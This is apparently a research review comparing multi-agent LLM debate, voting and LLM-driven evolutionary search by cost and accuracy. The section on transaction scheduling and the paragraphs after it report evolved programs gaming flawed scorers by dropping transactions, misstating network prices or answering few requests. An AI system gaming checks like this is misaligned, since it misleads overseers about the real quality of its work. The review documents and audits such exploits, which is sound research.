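- The stored text must match exactly from the first token. Every agent's prompt should therefore start with the question and the earlier answers in a fixed order, and any instruction meant for one agent should come last. If each prompt opens with that agent's own answer, the agents cannot share a cache.
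- Stored text becomes available only once the first response has started. Three agents that start at the same moment all miss it, so the program has to start one, wait for its first words and then start the others.
- The newest Claude models do not cache prompts of fewer than 512 tokens, which rules out the 100-token question in the example.
- The five minutes run from the start of a request. If a round takes longer than that, the next round finds nothing stored, unless the user has paid twice the input price to keep the text for an hour.

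At Opus 5.5 prices, a thousand of the nine-call debates would cost:

| Method | No caching | Caching, with one agent starting first |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent samples | $58 | $58 (prompt too short to cache) |
| Debate, last round only | $79 | $66 |
| Debate, full history | $90 | $66 |

With caching, the agents can read the whole history for the same price as the last round alone. A full-history prompt grows only at the end, so most of it is already in the cache. The last-round design replaces the old answers with new ones, so the storage charge applies to the whole prompt again. If all three agents start at once, the full-history debates cost $84 and most of the saving is lost.

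The effect is much larger for long documents. Debating the 20,000-token document costs 81 cents without caching and 20 cents with it. Caching cuts the cost of nine independent reviews from 77 cents to 19, so debate still costs about 5% more. These figures are calculated from list prices, and real programs may miss the cache more often. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* reported that caching cut the cost of a ten-turn conversation with long instructions by 53%, a measurement from the time of its Claude 3.5 models.

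### Waiting for the slowest agent

Nine independent samples run in parallel take about as long as the slowest one. A three-round debate takes at least three times as long as a typical response, because the rounds run in sequence and each lasts as long as its slowest agent. Hu and colleagues' debate has at least four sequential steps, including the moderator's verdict, while a vote among three agents has one.

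Caching helps a little. In the same ten-turn conversation, it cut the wait for the first word of a response from about ten seconds to 2.5. But it doesn't speed up the writing itself, which takes up most of a reasoning model's time.

Cutting tokens does not always reduce running time. Wu and colleagues replaced the debate history with a summary after each round. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open text-and-image model, this reduced the input from 59,200 tokens to 19,600, but the time per problem rose from 131 seconds to 139. A model can process thousands of input tokens in the time it takes to generate a few hundred, and each new round had to wait for the summary to be finished.

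### Giving the agents less to read

Apart from summaries, the simplest way to shorten what agents read is to show each agent only some of its peers' answers. In the running example, with six agents and two rounds, reading two answers instead of six reduces the total from 15,600 tokens to 8,400. Tian and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, to compare this arrangement with two of their own methods for filtering answers. On three of the benchmarks, the scores differed by less than the variation between runs.

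The two filters have opposite effects on token use. In the first, the model reads all the earlier answers, labels each one correct, incorrect or uncertain, and drops the incorrect ones before the next round. Because this adds an extra reading of every answer, debates with this filter used 13% to 41% more tokens than ordinary ones according to the paper's text, and 66% more in one case in its table. The second filter keeps only the answer with the lowest perplexity, a measure that is lower when the model assigned higher probabilities to the words it wrote. The model already calculated those probabilities when it wrote the answer, so the filter needs no extra call, and it saved about 30% of the tokens.

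*Self-Signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that shortens the answers themselves. It asks each agent to find where the others disagree with it and examines the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token affects the processing of another. The program keeps the passages with the highest weights and extends each to a complete phrase.

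Wu and colleagues go furthest by turning the debate history into an image. A small network, trained on about 85,000 text samples, converts the image into 256 tokens that the model reads instead of the text, however long the debate is. This cut the input by 92% and the time per problem from 131 seconds to 58.

| What the agents read | Model and test | Tokens relative to ordinary debate | Accuracy, ordinary debate → shortened |
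|---|---|---|---|
| Summary after each round | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, grade-school math | 0.33 (input only) | 77.6% → 80.2% |
| Picture of the history | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, grade-school math | 0.08 (input only) | 77.6% → 81.3% |
| Answers the model does not consider wrong | QwQ-32B, competition math | 1.27 | 79.2% → 79.6% |
| Lowest-perplexity answer | QwQ-32B, competition math | 0.67 | 79.2% → 75.0% |
| Lowest-perplexity answer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition math | 0.62 | 71.2% → 80.2% |
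| Passages with high attention | Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 0.73 | 39.5% → 41.7% |

Shortening the text often seems to improve accuracy, which is plausible because an agent can't adopt a wrong answer it never sees. But the evidence for several of these gains is weak. Wu and colleagues had to truncate the text history in the last round, which puts ordinary debate at a disadvantage. They also report 46.8% in one table and 76.3% in another for what appear to be the same model, settings and competition problems. The nine-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B came on a test where debate had done badly before the text was shortened, and a plain vote among six samples scored 82.0% with even fewer tokens. The two-point gain in the last row is small for a test of 100 questions.

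Carelessly shortening other agents' arguments can make a debate less accurate than having no debate. When Chen and colleagues kept the high-attention tokens without completing the phrases around them, accuracy fell to 34.5%, below the 37.7% of a single answer without debate. That system also let confident agents leave the debate after their first answer. With whole phrases, it scored 46.8% and used 53% of the tokens.

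Only someone who runs the model can access its attention weights or feed it a custom picture encoding, so many users cannot apply the most effective of these methods. Users of a closed model can still summarise, drop old rounds or limit which agents read each other's output, but all three can conflict with caching. If a summary changes every round, for example, none of it can be reused from the cache between rounds. The remaining savings may also be small. In the cached nine-call debate, reading accounts for $12 of the $66, so eliminating it entirely would cut the bill by only 18%.

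## Experiments on debate at equal budget

A debate takes more compute than the same number of independent samples, so it is worthwhile only if it produces better answers. The original experiment by Du and colleagues could not settle whether it does, because it gave debates a larger budget than the votes it compared them with. Later experiments have given both methods equal budgets, though they have not all measured budget in the same unit.

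### Nine turns against nine samples

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* holds the number of calls equal by setting a three-round debate among three copies of a model against a vote among nine independent answers. The experiment covered 23 open models from eleven developers, from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, with 100 problems per task. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine samples |
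|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three tasks where the models had room to improve. Voting did about as well as debate on two of them and 2.3 points better on the commonsense questions. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

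During debate, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, counting each agent on each problem as a separate case. Debate therefore improved accuracy, but a vote over fresh samples improved it at least as much with the same number of calls.

Sampling had a bigger lead over debate on longer answers. The models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, and three other models checked each claim against a reference article. Among the claims that were either confirmed or contradicted by the article, 54.6% were correct when a single agent wrote the biography, 55.6% after a debate and 64.6% across nine independent biographies. Part of that nine-point lead comes from the scoring, which pooled claims from all nine independent biographies but from only three after a debate, so one bad biography had less effect on the sampling score.

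### What more rounds and different models add

The same study ran ten teams, each with three different models, for one to five rounds. A one-round run is just a vote among the three models' answers.

| Rounds | Calls | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 84.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 87.2% |
| 3 | 9 | 87.4% |
| 4 | 12 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 15 | 87.0% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the first exchange of answers. The next nine calls do not reliably improve accuracy, and on commonsense questions it fell from 81.0% after two rounds to 78.6% after five. The weakest teams gained the most from the first exchange, rising from 61.5% to 74.2%, but later lost some of that gain.

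Anyone who does want a debate should therefore usually stop after two rounds. With three agents, a 100-token question and 300-token answers, two rounds take 5,100 tokens and three rounds with the full history take 11,700, while six independent samples would take 2,400.

Using different models in a debate did not make it better than voting either. Across 80 three-model teams, debate averaged 88.4%, while voting over nine independent samples from the same three models averaged 89.4%. The gap was almost the same on a second set of problems. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* also tested teams built from two or four models, for a total of 20 comparisons of debate with voting, each covering one type of team on one task. Voting was significantly better in five. Debate was significantly better in one, by 2.8 points, when five agents drawn from four models answered academic questions, but one win in 20 could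 easily be luck.

Mixing models helped, but the benefit came from voting. In 19 cases, debates among weak or middling models scored at least ten points higher than their best member did alone. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with a plain vote over the same models.

Telling three copies of a model to reason as different personas, such as a chess grandmaster or a Roman jurist, lowered scores by up to 4.4 points on average compared with a debate without personas. Three nearly identical personas lowered scores even more, so the differences between personas did not cause the drop.

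### Two hidden handicaps

Technical limits can make either method look worse than it is. In the first runs of *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate trailed sampling by 1.84 points. Five of the models wrote such long reasoning that the debate filled their context windows, and in later rounds they had no room to answer. The scoring program counted their empty responses as wrong. After the researchers reran those debates with larger windows, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. One model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 24% with a 16,000-token window to 82% with a 131,000-token window.

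A token limit set in error also favoured debate. In a pilot with seven models on GPQA, debate scored four points higher than sampling, and with the full set of 23 models it scored 3.2 points higher. The researchers then noticed that their software had limited eight of the reasoning models to 4,096 thinking tokens instead of 40,960. The limit hurt independent samples more, because each one had to solve a hard problem from scratch, while agents in later rounds of debate could start from their peers' answers. With the full allowance, a single agent scored 49.1%, debate 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

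The software had overlooked models from the Qwen3 and Nemotron families. The same limit may explain why all three Qwen3.5 models scored four to seven points higher on grade-school math with debate than with voting. If so, the main results slightly understate how well voting does.

The corrected GPQA runs favoured debate on one measure, the amount of text generated. Debate typically produced 0.6 times as much as the nine samples, with about the same accuracy, because agents in later rounds reached a conclusion sooner. But third-round prompts had grown to between 100,000 and 112,000 tokens for the models that reasoned at the greatest length, so whether debate cost less overall depends on the price of input and how much of it the provider can cache.

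### Ten agents who revise alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with a different rival. Ten copies of a small model answered each question, revised their answers twice and voted. In the debate, each agent read its nine peers' answers before revising. In the control, which they call isolated self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer. The number of agents, the number of rounds and the instruction to revise were all the same, so both versions made 30 calls. Their token use was far from equal:

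| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard math, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Hard math, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Hard math, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Hard academic questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
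| Hard academic questions, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Hard academic questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored lower in all six comparisons while using 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. Neither of the Llama differences is statistically significant. For Qwen on hard math, the significance test compared debate with a third version, in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems before revising. That version scored 63.2%, higher than debate, in which agents read reasoning about the same problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated reasoning may have helped by showing useful arithmetic steps, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that answers improve because the arguments are relevant.

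Ministral and Qwen agents failed in different ways. Ministral agents with a correct answer to a hard math problem abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' answers. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 53.0% of those problems, but it was chosen by vote on only 20.7%. Qwen agents corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, but they also tended to adopt the previous round's most common answer, doing so 85.5% of the time on the academic questions. Limiting Qwen agents to two peers' answers reduced this tendency only a little, and debate still did not beat self-correction.

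Parts of the setup put debate at a disadvantage. Agents read only about 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, with the most confident peer's shown first. On the math test, they could write at most 350 tokens per turn. In a pilot on the academic questions, the same limit had caused Ministral in particular to break the required answer format, so the limit, as well as its peers' arguments, may have contributed to its collapse on math.

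The name self-correction can also mislead, because the ten agents voted as well as revised. Bertalanič and Fortuna credit revision for the large gains over a single answer, but some of the gains may come from the vote, which a single agent does not have. The experiment shows that reading peers' responses did not help a group that was already revising and voting, but it does not show that a lone model can reliably correct itself.

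Another way to use the budget is to let one agent think longer. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave a single Qwen agent ten times the usual output allowance, and it beat the debate by six points on the academic questions. Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with multi-agent systems on questions that require combining several facts. With equal numbers of thinking tokens, one long chain of reasoning often did as well or better, as *Think More or Read More?* reports. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, long reasoning helped more than any other change, especially when combined with a vote.

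### A study that favours debate

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 34 configurations of several methods on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using Llama 3.1 70B. One of the methods was mixture-of-agents, in which several calls propose answers, the next layer of calls reads all the proposals and writes improved ones, and a final call merges them into a single answer. The best configuration of each method scored as follows:

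| Method | Best configuration | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | – | 1 | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 samples | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

Wunderlich and colleagues compare the methods by estimated running time. Their formula accounts for arithmetic operations and the time spent loading the model's weights from memory. Writing is slow because each new token requires loading the weights again. On the hardware they assume, reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one.

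The choice of unit can change a comparison a great deal. The nine-call debate with full history, again with a 100-token question and 300-token answers, would pay for these numbers of independent samples:

| What the budget counts | Cost of the debate relative to nine samples | Samples the same budget buys |
|---|---|---|
| Calls or generated tokens | 1.0 | 9 |
| Running time, with reading at a twelfth of writing | 1.2 | 11 |
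| Price, with input at a fifth of output | 1.6 | 14 |
| All tokens equally | 3.25 | 29 |

Debate therefore benefits when the budget is measured in a unit that gives little weight to reading. But this does not explain the result, because voting stopped improving at about ten samples in the experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues. Giving voting a budget of 14 or 29 samples would probably not have closed the gap.

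The choice of test does not explain the difference either, since *Beyond Symmetric Agents* also used questions from MMLU-Pro, and voting led debate on them by 62.8% to 60.8%. The models are a more plausible reason, since most of those 23 were much smaller than Llama 70B. Yet the largest, Llama 4 Scout, scored 70% with debate and 71% with voting on the same test. The number of agents and rounds may matter too. Four agents with two rounds is a better use of eight calls than a third round would be, and the five-agent teams in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* came closer to matching voting than most of the three-agent teams did.

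Chance could also account for much of the difference. Debate's lead of 1.3 points amounts to 13 questions out of 1,000, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. All the methods answered the same questions, so the uncertainty about the difference may be smaller than those margins suggest. But Wunderlich and colleagues picked the best score for each method, and debate had more configurations to pick from because the numbers of agents and rounds can both vary.

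The evidence is stronger for mixture-of-agents than for debate. It beat voting by a larger margin, 2.7 points, and was also among the most efficient methods on a second set of reasoning tasks and with a smaller model. It differs from debate in two ways that could matter. Each layer receives only the previous layer's proposals, so prompts do not keep growing, and a final call writes the answer instead of counting votes. The study therefore gives more support to merging agents' answers than to having agents debate.

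In both studies, two rounds of debate were enough. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the budget is at most about three times the compute needed for a single answer, and found that adding a fifth agent to a debate lowered accuracy. Extra compute helped most on difficult questions. At 15 to 20 times the compute of one answer, average accuracy across all methods rose from 8.4% to 17.4% on the hardest questions but only from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy ones.

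Using a better model made more difference than any of the methods. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored below 53% in every configuration, including some that used more compute than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 64.3%.

### Why discussion adds little to a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers one explanation. It models the agents' belief in the right answer as a martingale, a quantity whose expected value after the next step equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. In this model, individual debates can raise or lower the belief, but on average it stays where the first answers put it.

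A simplified case shows why this favours voting. Suppose two of three agents have the right answer, and in every round each agent adopts an answer picked at random from the group. Each then has a two-thirds chance of being right, so the expected number of right answers remains two. Eventually all three agree, and their answer is right two times out of three. A vote before any discussion would have been right every time. If only one agent had started with the right answer, discussion would have led the group to it one time in three, and a vote never would. When each agent starts with a 60% chance of being right, these debates end with the right answer 60% of the time, while an immediate vote among three gets it 65% of the time.

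Real agents do not copy at random. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly two to one. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. These results are better than a martingale predicts, though Ministral did much worse on hard math. The martingale is therefore best treated as a baseline, which debate beats when agents recognise sound arguments more often than they are persuaded by bad ones. The experiments suggest that debate between small models improves on a single answer but does not beat a vote over new samples that uses the same number of calls.

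Votes have a limit of their own, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Think More or Read More?* gives the number of independent voters that N agents are worth as

N / (1 + ρ(N − 1))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.3, three agents are worth 1.9 independent voters, nine are worth 2.6, and no number of agents is worth more than 3.3. This would explain why both voting and debate stop improving after a handful of agents.

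The same paper adds the cost of reading. It assumes that everything an agent reads and writes has to fit into one window of W tokens. With a question of q tokens, peer messages of L tokens each and a small overhead c, an agent in a group of N has this much room to think:

g = W − q − (N − 1)L − c

An agent that reads no peers keeps all of W − q − c. The paper then models an agent's accuracy as p × φ(g), where p is its accuracy with no token limit and φ(g) is the fraction of p it reaches with g tokens. In measurements on real models, φ stays near zero until g is large enough for a typical solution, then rises steeply and levels off.

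For the same number of agents, voting without reading is at least as accurate as the first vote in a debate, because each voter has at least as much room to think. Debate can do better only if reading raises the attainable accuracy by some amount Δp that outweighs the lost room:

Δp × φ(g with reading) > p × (φ(g without reading) − φ(g with reading))

Suppose p is 80%, a typical solution takes 300 tokens, the question takes 100, and each of five agents reads four messages of 150 tokens. With a 1,200-token window and a typical curve for φ, reading the messages cuts the space for reasoning from 1,100 tokens to 500. The messages then have to raise the attainable accuracy by about ten points to break even. With a 6,000-token window, agents have far more space than they need whether or not they read messages, so the gain needed to break even is practically zero.

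The proof covers only the vote before agents revise, so revision could still make up the difference. The researchers therefore also ran debates with one round of revision, using five models, four tasks, seven window sizes and various group sizes. With the same window and number of agents, voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 settings. The difference was statistically significant in voting's favor in 57% of the settings and in debate's favor in 0.5%. For one model on grade-school math, voting led by 42 points with a 1,200-token window but by less than one point with a 6,000-token window, and the gap stayed near zero in windows of up to 32,000 tokens. The researchers also measured Δp directly in four cases and found small effects in both directions.

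Many of voting's wins in that experiment thus come from context windows much smaller than those of current models. The paper gives this as a reason why Wunderlich and colleagues found the opposite, since their agents could read each other's arguments without losing room to reason. With ample room, the theory predicts that debate and voting will be about equally accurate unless peers' arguments help. If they don't help, the extra reading uses compute without improving accuracy.

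Tight windows also limit the useful size of a group. In the paper's main example, debate worked best with about five agents. With eight, so little room remained in the window that accuracy collapsed. A single agent did at least as well as the debating group in 47% of the 980 settings.

### Debating only when it might help

A program could try to limit debate to the questions where it helps and avoid wasting money on the rest. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) does this with a statistical test for deciding when there is enough data. Three models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) debate, and a judge model scores their agreement from 0 to 1 after each round. The program uses 40 calibration questions to estimate which scores are typical of debates that end in a right answer and which are typical of those that end in a wrong one. It then calculates how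 much more likely the latest score is in a debate that ends in a right answer than in one that ends in a wrong answer, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total.

With target error rates of 5%, the debate stops with an accepted answer when the total reaches 2.94, or with a warning that the agents are not converging usefully when it falls to −2.94. Otherwise the agents debate for another round, up to a maximum of eight.

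| Test | Method | Accuracy | Calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vote among three | 99.0% | 3 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K | Five-round debate | 99.0% | 15 | 42.2 |
| GSM8K | Debate with early stopping | 97.0% | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| MMLU | Vote among three | 94.4% | 3 | 12.0 |
| MMLU | Five-round debate | 93.8% | 15 | 52.5 |
| MMLU | Debate with early stopping | 94.2% | 32.0 | 116.1 |

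On grade-school math, early stopping reduced the number of calls by a factor of 3.7 compared with a fixed five-round debate, because nearly every debate ended after one round. A one-round debate is just a vote among three agents, plus a call to the judge. On MMLU, early stopping made 2.1 times as many calls as the fixed debate because the judge's scores didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The average score was 0.93 when the final answer was right and 0.95 when it was wrong, so the total hardly changed and 99.5% of debates ran to the limit.

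No difference in accuracy within either test is statistically significant, and scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement. Still, the five-round debate made five times as many calls as the vote without improving accuracy, and the models were much stronger than those in the other experiments.

Calibration itself took 1,280 calls if each of the 40 questions ran for eight rounds with three agents and a judge. The savings on grade-school math would offset those calls after about 120 questions. On a task like MMLU, calibration is also useful because the user can learn in advance that the judge cannot tell good agreement from bad, and decide not to deploy the system. Morandi suggests that a judge might do better if it read the whole debate instead of only the agents' latest positions.

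*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between models to decide whether to make more calls. Two different models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, first answer independently. If they agree, the program accepts the answer after those two calls. If they disagree, they criticise each other's reasoning until they agree, reach a limit on rounds, or get stuck repeatedly swapping answers or repeating their own. If they still disagree, the program adds more agents, only some of which see a summary of the debate, and takes a weighted vote.

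This system reached 54.0% on GPQA and 85.2% on a set of competition math problems, while the best of three other debate systems that used the same pair of models scored 51.0% and 81.2%. Those comparisons omit a plain vote across the two models, and *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found that such voting produced most of the gain from mixed teams. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ordinary debate among copies of one model beat voting by 0.6 points with Llama and 0.9 with Qwen, but used more than four times as many tokens.

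Using agreement as a signal that an answer is right takes little compute, but two models can make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues report that answers on which the pair agreed were right more than 75% of the time. The wrong answers among these never reach the debate stage, so debate cannot correct them. An overseer would especially want to catch these errors, because nothing in the agents' behaviour marks them as doubtful.

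Two other systems, DOWN (Eo and colleagues, 2025) and iMAD (Fan and colleagues, 2025), use adaptive triggers or trained classifiers to try to predict which questions need a debate, and skip it for the rest. They have to find questions that the models first answer wrong but would answer correctly after a debate, and those can be rare. When Morandi's three models voted without debate, they answered only about 56 of every 1,000 MMLU questions wrong, and a debate would correct only some of those. Questions on which a debate changes nothing are much more common, so they are probably easier to recognise.

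That fits what Hu and colleagues found when they tried to route questions between voting and debate. Using statistical signals, they could identify cases where a debate was unlikely to spoil a right answer, but not cases where it was useful. A router that relies only on these signals can avoid harmful debates, but it would still run many that leave the answer unchanged, each costing 2.4 times as much as a vote at their prices.

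## Experiments on evolutionary search at equal budget

The baseline for evolutionary search, as for debate, is independent sampling, which here means keeping the best of many fresh attempts. Papers on evolutionary search usually give both methods the same number of proposals, which is fair only if a rewrite uses as many tokens as a fresh attempt. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in tokens between the two.

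The IBM Research team replayed the logs of 600 runs, 40 for each combination of three search methods and five tasks. Each run had 200 iterations with one proposal per iteration, so each combination had 8,000 proposals, all written by GPT-5 mini. The methods were OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve that keeps several populations and an archive of past programs; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for choosing parents; and AdaEvolve, which adjusts the search based on its progress.

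Three of the tasks come from computer systems: placing AI models on shared processors (PRISM), sending data to many cloud regions cheaply (Cloudcast), and ordering database transactions so that they finish sooner. The other two are mathematical: fitting circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, and placing points in a triangle to maximize the area of the smallest triangle formed by any three of them (the Heilbronn problem). For the comparison, the model also wrote 8,000 independent programs per task.

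### What a proposal costs

An independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000 tokens, depending on the task. A proposal in an evolutionary search used 15,600 to 38,600, and the average ratio was 5.7. As in debate, the main reason is that the model has to read earlier work. The prompt for an independent sample contains only the task description, while the prompt for a proposal also contains the current program and part of the archive. Both grow during a run, so later proposals use more tokens than early ones. A proposal also takes 1.3 to 1.8 calls on average, because the software retries failed requests and some methods make extra calls to steer the search.

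OpenEvolve averaged 23,000 tokens per proposal, EvoX 27,000 and AdaEvolve 33,900. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many tokens per proposal as OpenEvolve, so comparing the two at an equal number of proposals gives AdaEvolve nearly twice the compute.

A set of forty runs of one method on one task used between 108 and 309 million tokens in total, with an average of 194 million. The highest total came from 8,000 proposals at 38,600 tokens each. A single run therefore averaged about 4.9 million tokens, which would cost at least $19 without caching at Anthropic's Opus 5.5 price of $4 per million input tokens.

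Counting calls instead of proposals corrects little of this, because a call in an evolutionary search used 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as a sampling call. Counting tokens, by contrast, overstates how much more evolutionary search costs in dollars. Suppose a rewrite reads 24,000 tokens and writes 4,000, while a fresh attempt reads 1,000 and writes 4,000. The rewrite uses 5.6 times as many tokens, but at Opus 5.5 prices it costs 17.6 cents against 8.4, only 2.1 times as much.

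### The result at equal tokens

At 5,000 tokens per sample and 25,000 per proposal, a budget of 40 million tokens covers 8,000 samples or 1,600 proposals. The proposals could be divided into eight runs of 200 iterations or 40 runs of 40. For each budget, Oved and colleagues used the split with the highest expected score and divided that score by the expected best score among the independent samples. A ratio of 1.05 means evolution scored 5% higher.

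| Task | Cost of a proposal relative to a sample | Score ratio, equal proposals | Score ratio, equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.37% |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 3.63% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 0.00% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 0.44% |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38% |

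In 12 of the 15 pairs, evolution's advantage was 5% or less, and in one of those (OpenEvolve on Cloudcast) sampling was slightly ahead. The other three pairs are the three methods on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution led by 23% to 28%.

Switching the unit from proposals to tokens accounts for little of this. The average ratio fell only from 1.09 at equal proposals to 1.07 at equal tokens, and the number of pairs within 5% rose from 11 to 12. Evolution's lead was already small on most tasks, and drawing several times as many samples did not improve sampling's scores much because they had nearly stopped rising. A comparison at equal prices would probably give a result between the two.

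The study's comparison stops at 28 to 48 million tokens, where the supply of independent samples runs out, so it uses only about a fifth of the evolutionary logs. Evolution was still improving at that point, so Oved and colleagues describe its margins as lower bounds. However, they chose the best split between runs and iterations in hindsight, which favors evolution because someone starting a new search cannot do the same.

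A 5% margin can matter more than it seems. Published circle-packing records differ only in the eighth decimal place, so a method that falls 4% short is no use to someone who wants a record. A company that spends millions on data transfer would also care about 5%. The Cloudcast margins are uncertain, with 95% intervals reaching 18% and 19% for two of the methods.

The choice of model matters even more. The pattern held with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two mathematical tasks, where evolution led by 1% to 7% on circle packing and by 17% to 26% on Heilbronn. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three systems tasks, evolution led in all nine pairs, by 6% to 59% and by 30% on average. With GPT-5 mini, it never led by more than 5% on the same tasks. Perhaps Gemini's first attempts left more room for improvement, but the experiment does not test that. The finding that sampling nearly matches evolution on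 most tasks therefore comes mainly from results with GPT-5 mini.

### A schedule with three transactions

Before Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs, the largest advantage in the study was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as much as sampling. The scorer gives each program three workloads of 100 transactions and awards

1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

where the makespan is the time that the schedules take to finish. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions with a makespan of 227, for a score of 4,386. AdaEvolve's best had a makespan of 46 and scored 21,277, because it scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297. The scorer checked that a schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but never checked that it contained all of them. With incomplete schedules excluded, AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06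 to 1.02.

Any method that keeps the best of many candidates is likely to find such a flaw. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits it, a set of 8,000 has a 55% chance of including at least one exploit. Evolution makes this worse because it uses high-scoring programs as parents. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs were all exploits, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level. A search might also reach an exploit gradually, since leaving out even a few transactions shortens the schedule. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload and completed the other two workloads.

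Only three of the 120 runs on this task ended with an incomplete schedule as their best program. They still determined the ranking, because when only the best of 40 runs is reported, a single bad run can set the result.

Two other scorers had similar faults. Cloudcast calculated each plan's cost from network prices that the program itself supplied, so a program could make its plan look cheap by misstating them. Rerunning such a program gives the same false cost, and only a comparison with the real network reveals the error. PRISM accepted programs that answered just 2% of requests, and such programs had the top score in 22 of 120 runs until the researchers filtered them out. The two mathematical scorers check the output itself, and the audit found no exploits in them.

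Checking for exploits need not take much compute. The researchers re-ran a candidate only if it would have set a new record among valid programs, which took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. Knowing what to check is harder, particularly if the scorer is a model judging quality instead of a program that can count transactions.

### More runs or longer runs

The same group, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, asked how to divide a fixed number of proposals between separate runs and iterations within each run. For a budget of about 800 proposals, these splits gave the best expected scores on the systems tasks:

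| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 4 runs of 196 | 36 runs of 22 | 7 runs of 115 |
| Cloudcast | 6 runs of 134 | 5 runs of 162 | 7 runs of 114 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4 runs of 198 | 13 runs of 60 | 19 runs of 40 |

No single split of the budget is best for every method and task, but some of the differences are negligible. On PRISM, EvoX scored 26.254 with one run and 26.256 with the best of 40, so almost any split would have given about the same score. The transaction figures include the incomplete schedules because this study kept the official scores. AdaEvolve did best there with runs of 40 iterations, probably because it found the exploit early.

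The ranking of methods also changed with the number of runs. On Heilbronn, where the scores are trustworthy, AdaEvolve led with one run (0.0304 against 0.0296 for EvoX), but EvoX led slightly on the best of 40 runs (0.0352 against 0.0350). Most papers report one to three runs, which is too few to distinguish methods with scores this close. Forty runs raised EvoX's score by 19% over a single run but used 40 times the budget.

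*Evolution or Illusion?* measures budget in proposals rather than tokens. Because later proposals have longer prompts, counting tokens would favor shorter runs somewhat more. Separate runs also take less time because they can run in parallel.

Evolutionary search makes most of its progress early. In *Relay, Don't Route* (2026), Luo, Huang and colleagues logged 60 runs of 100 generations each, using a cheap and a strong model on three tasks. The first 20 generations produced 76% of the total improvement with the cheap model and 79% with the strong one. A typical run found a new best program only seven times. Zhang and colleagues also found that most improvements on the best score came in early generations.

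Dropping the weakest runs in stages is safer than continuing only the early leader, because early rankings are unreliable. For the cheap model's runs, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between the ranking at generation 20 and the final ranking, rising to 0.62 by generation 50.

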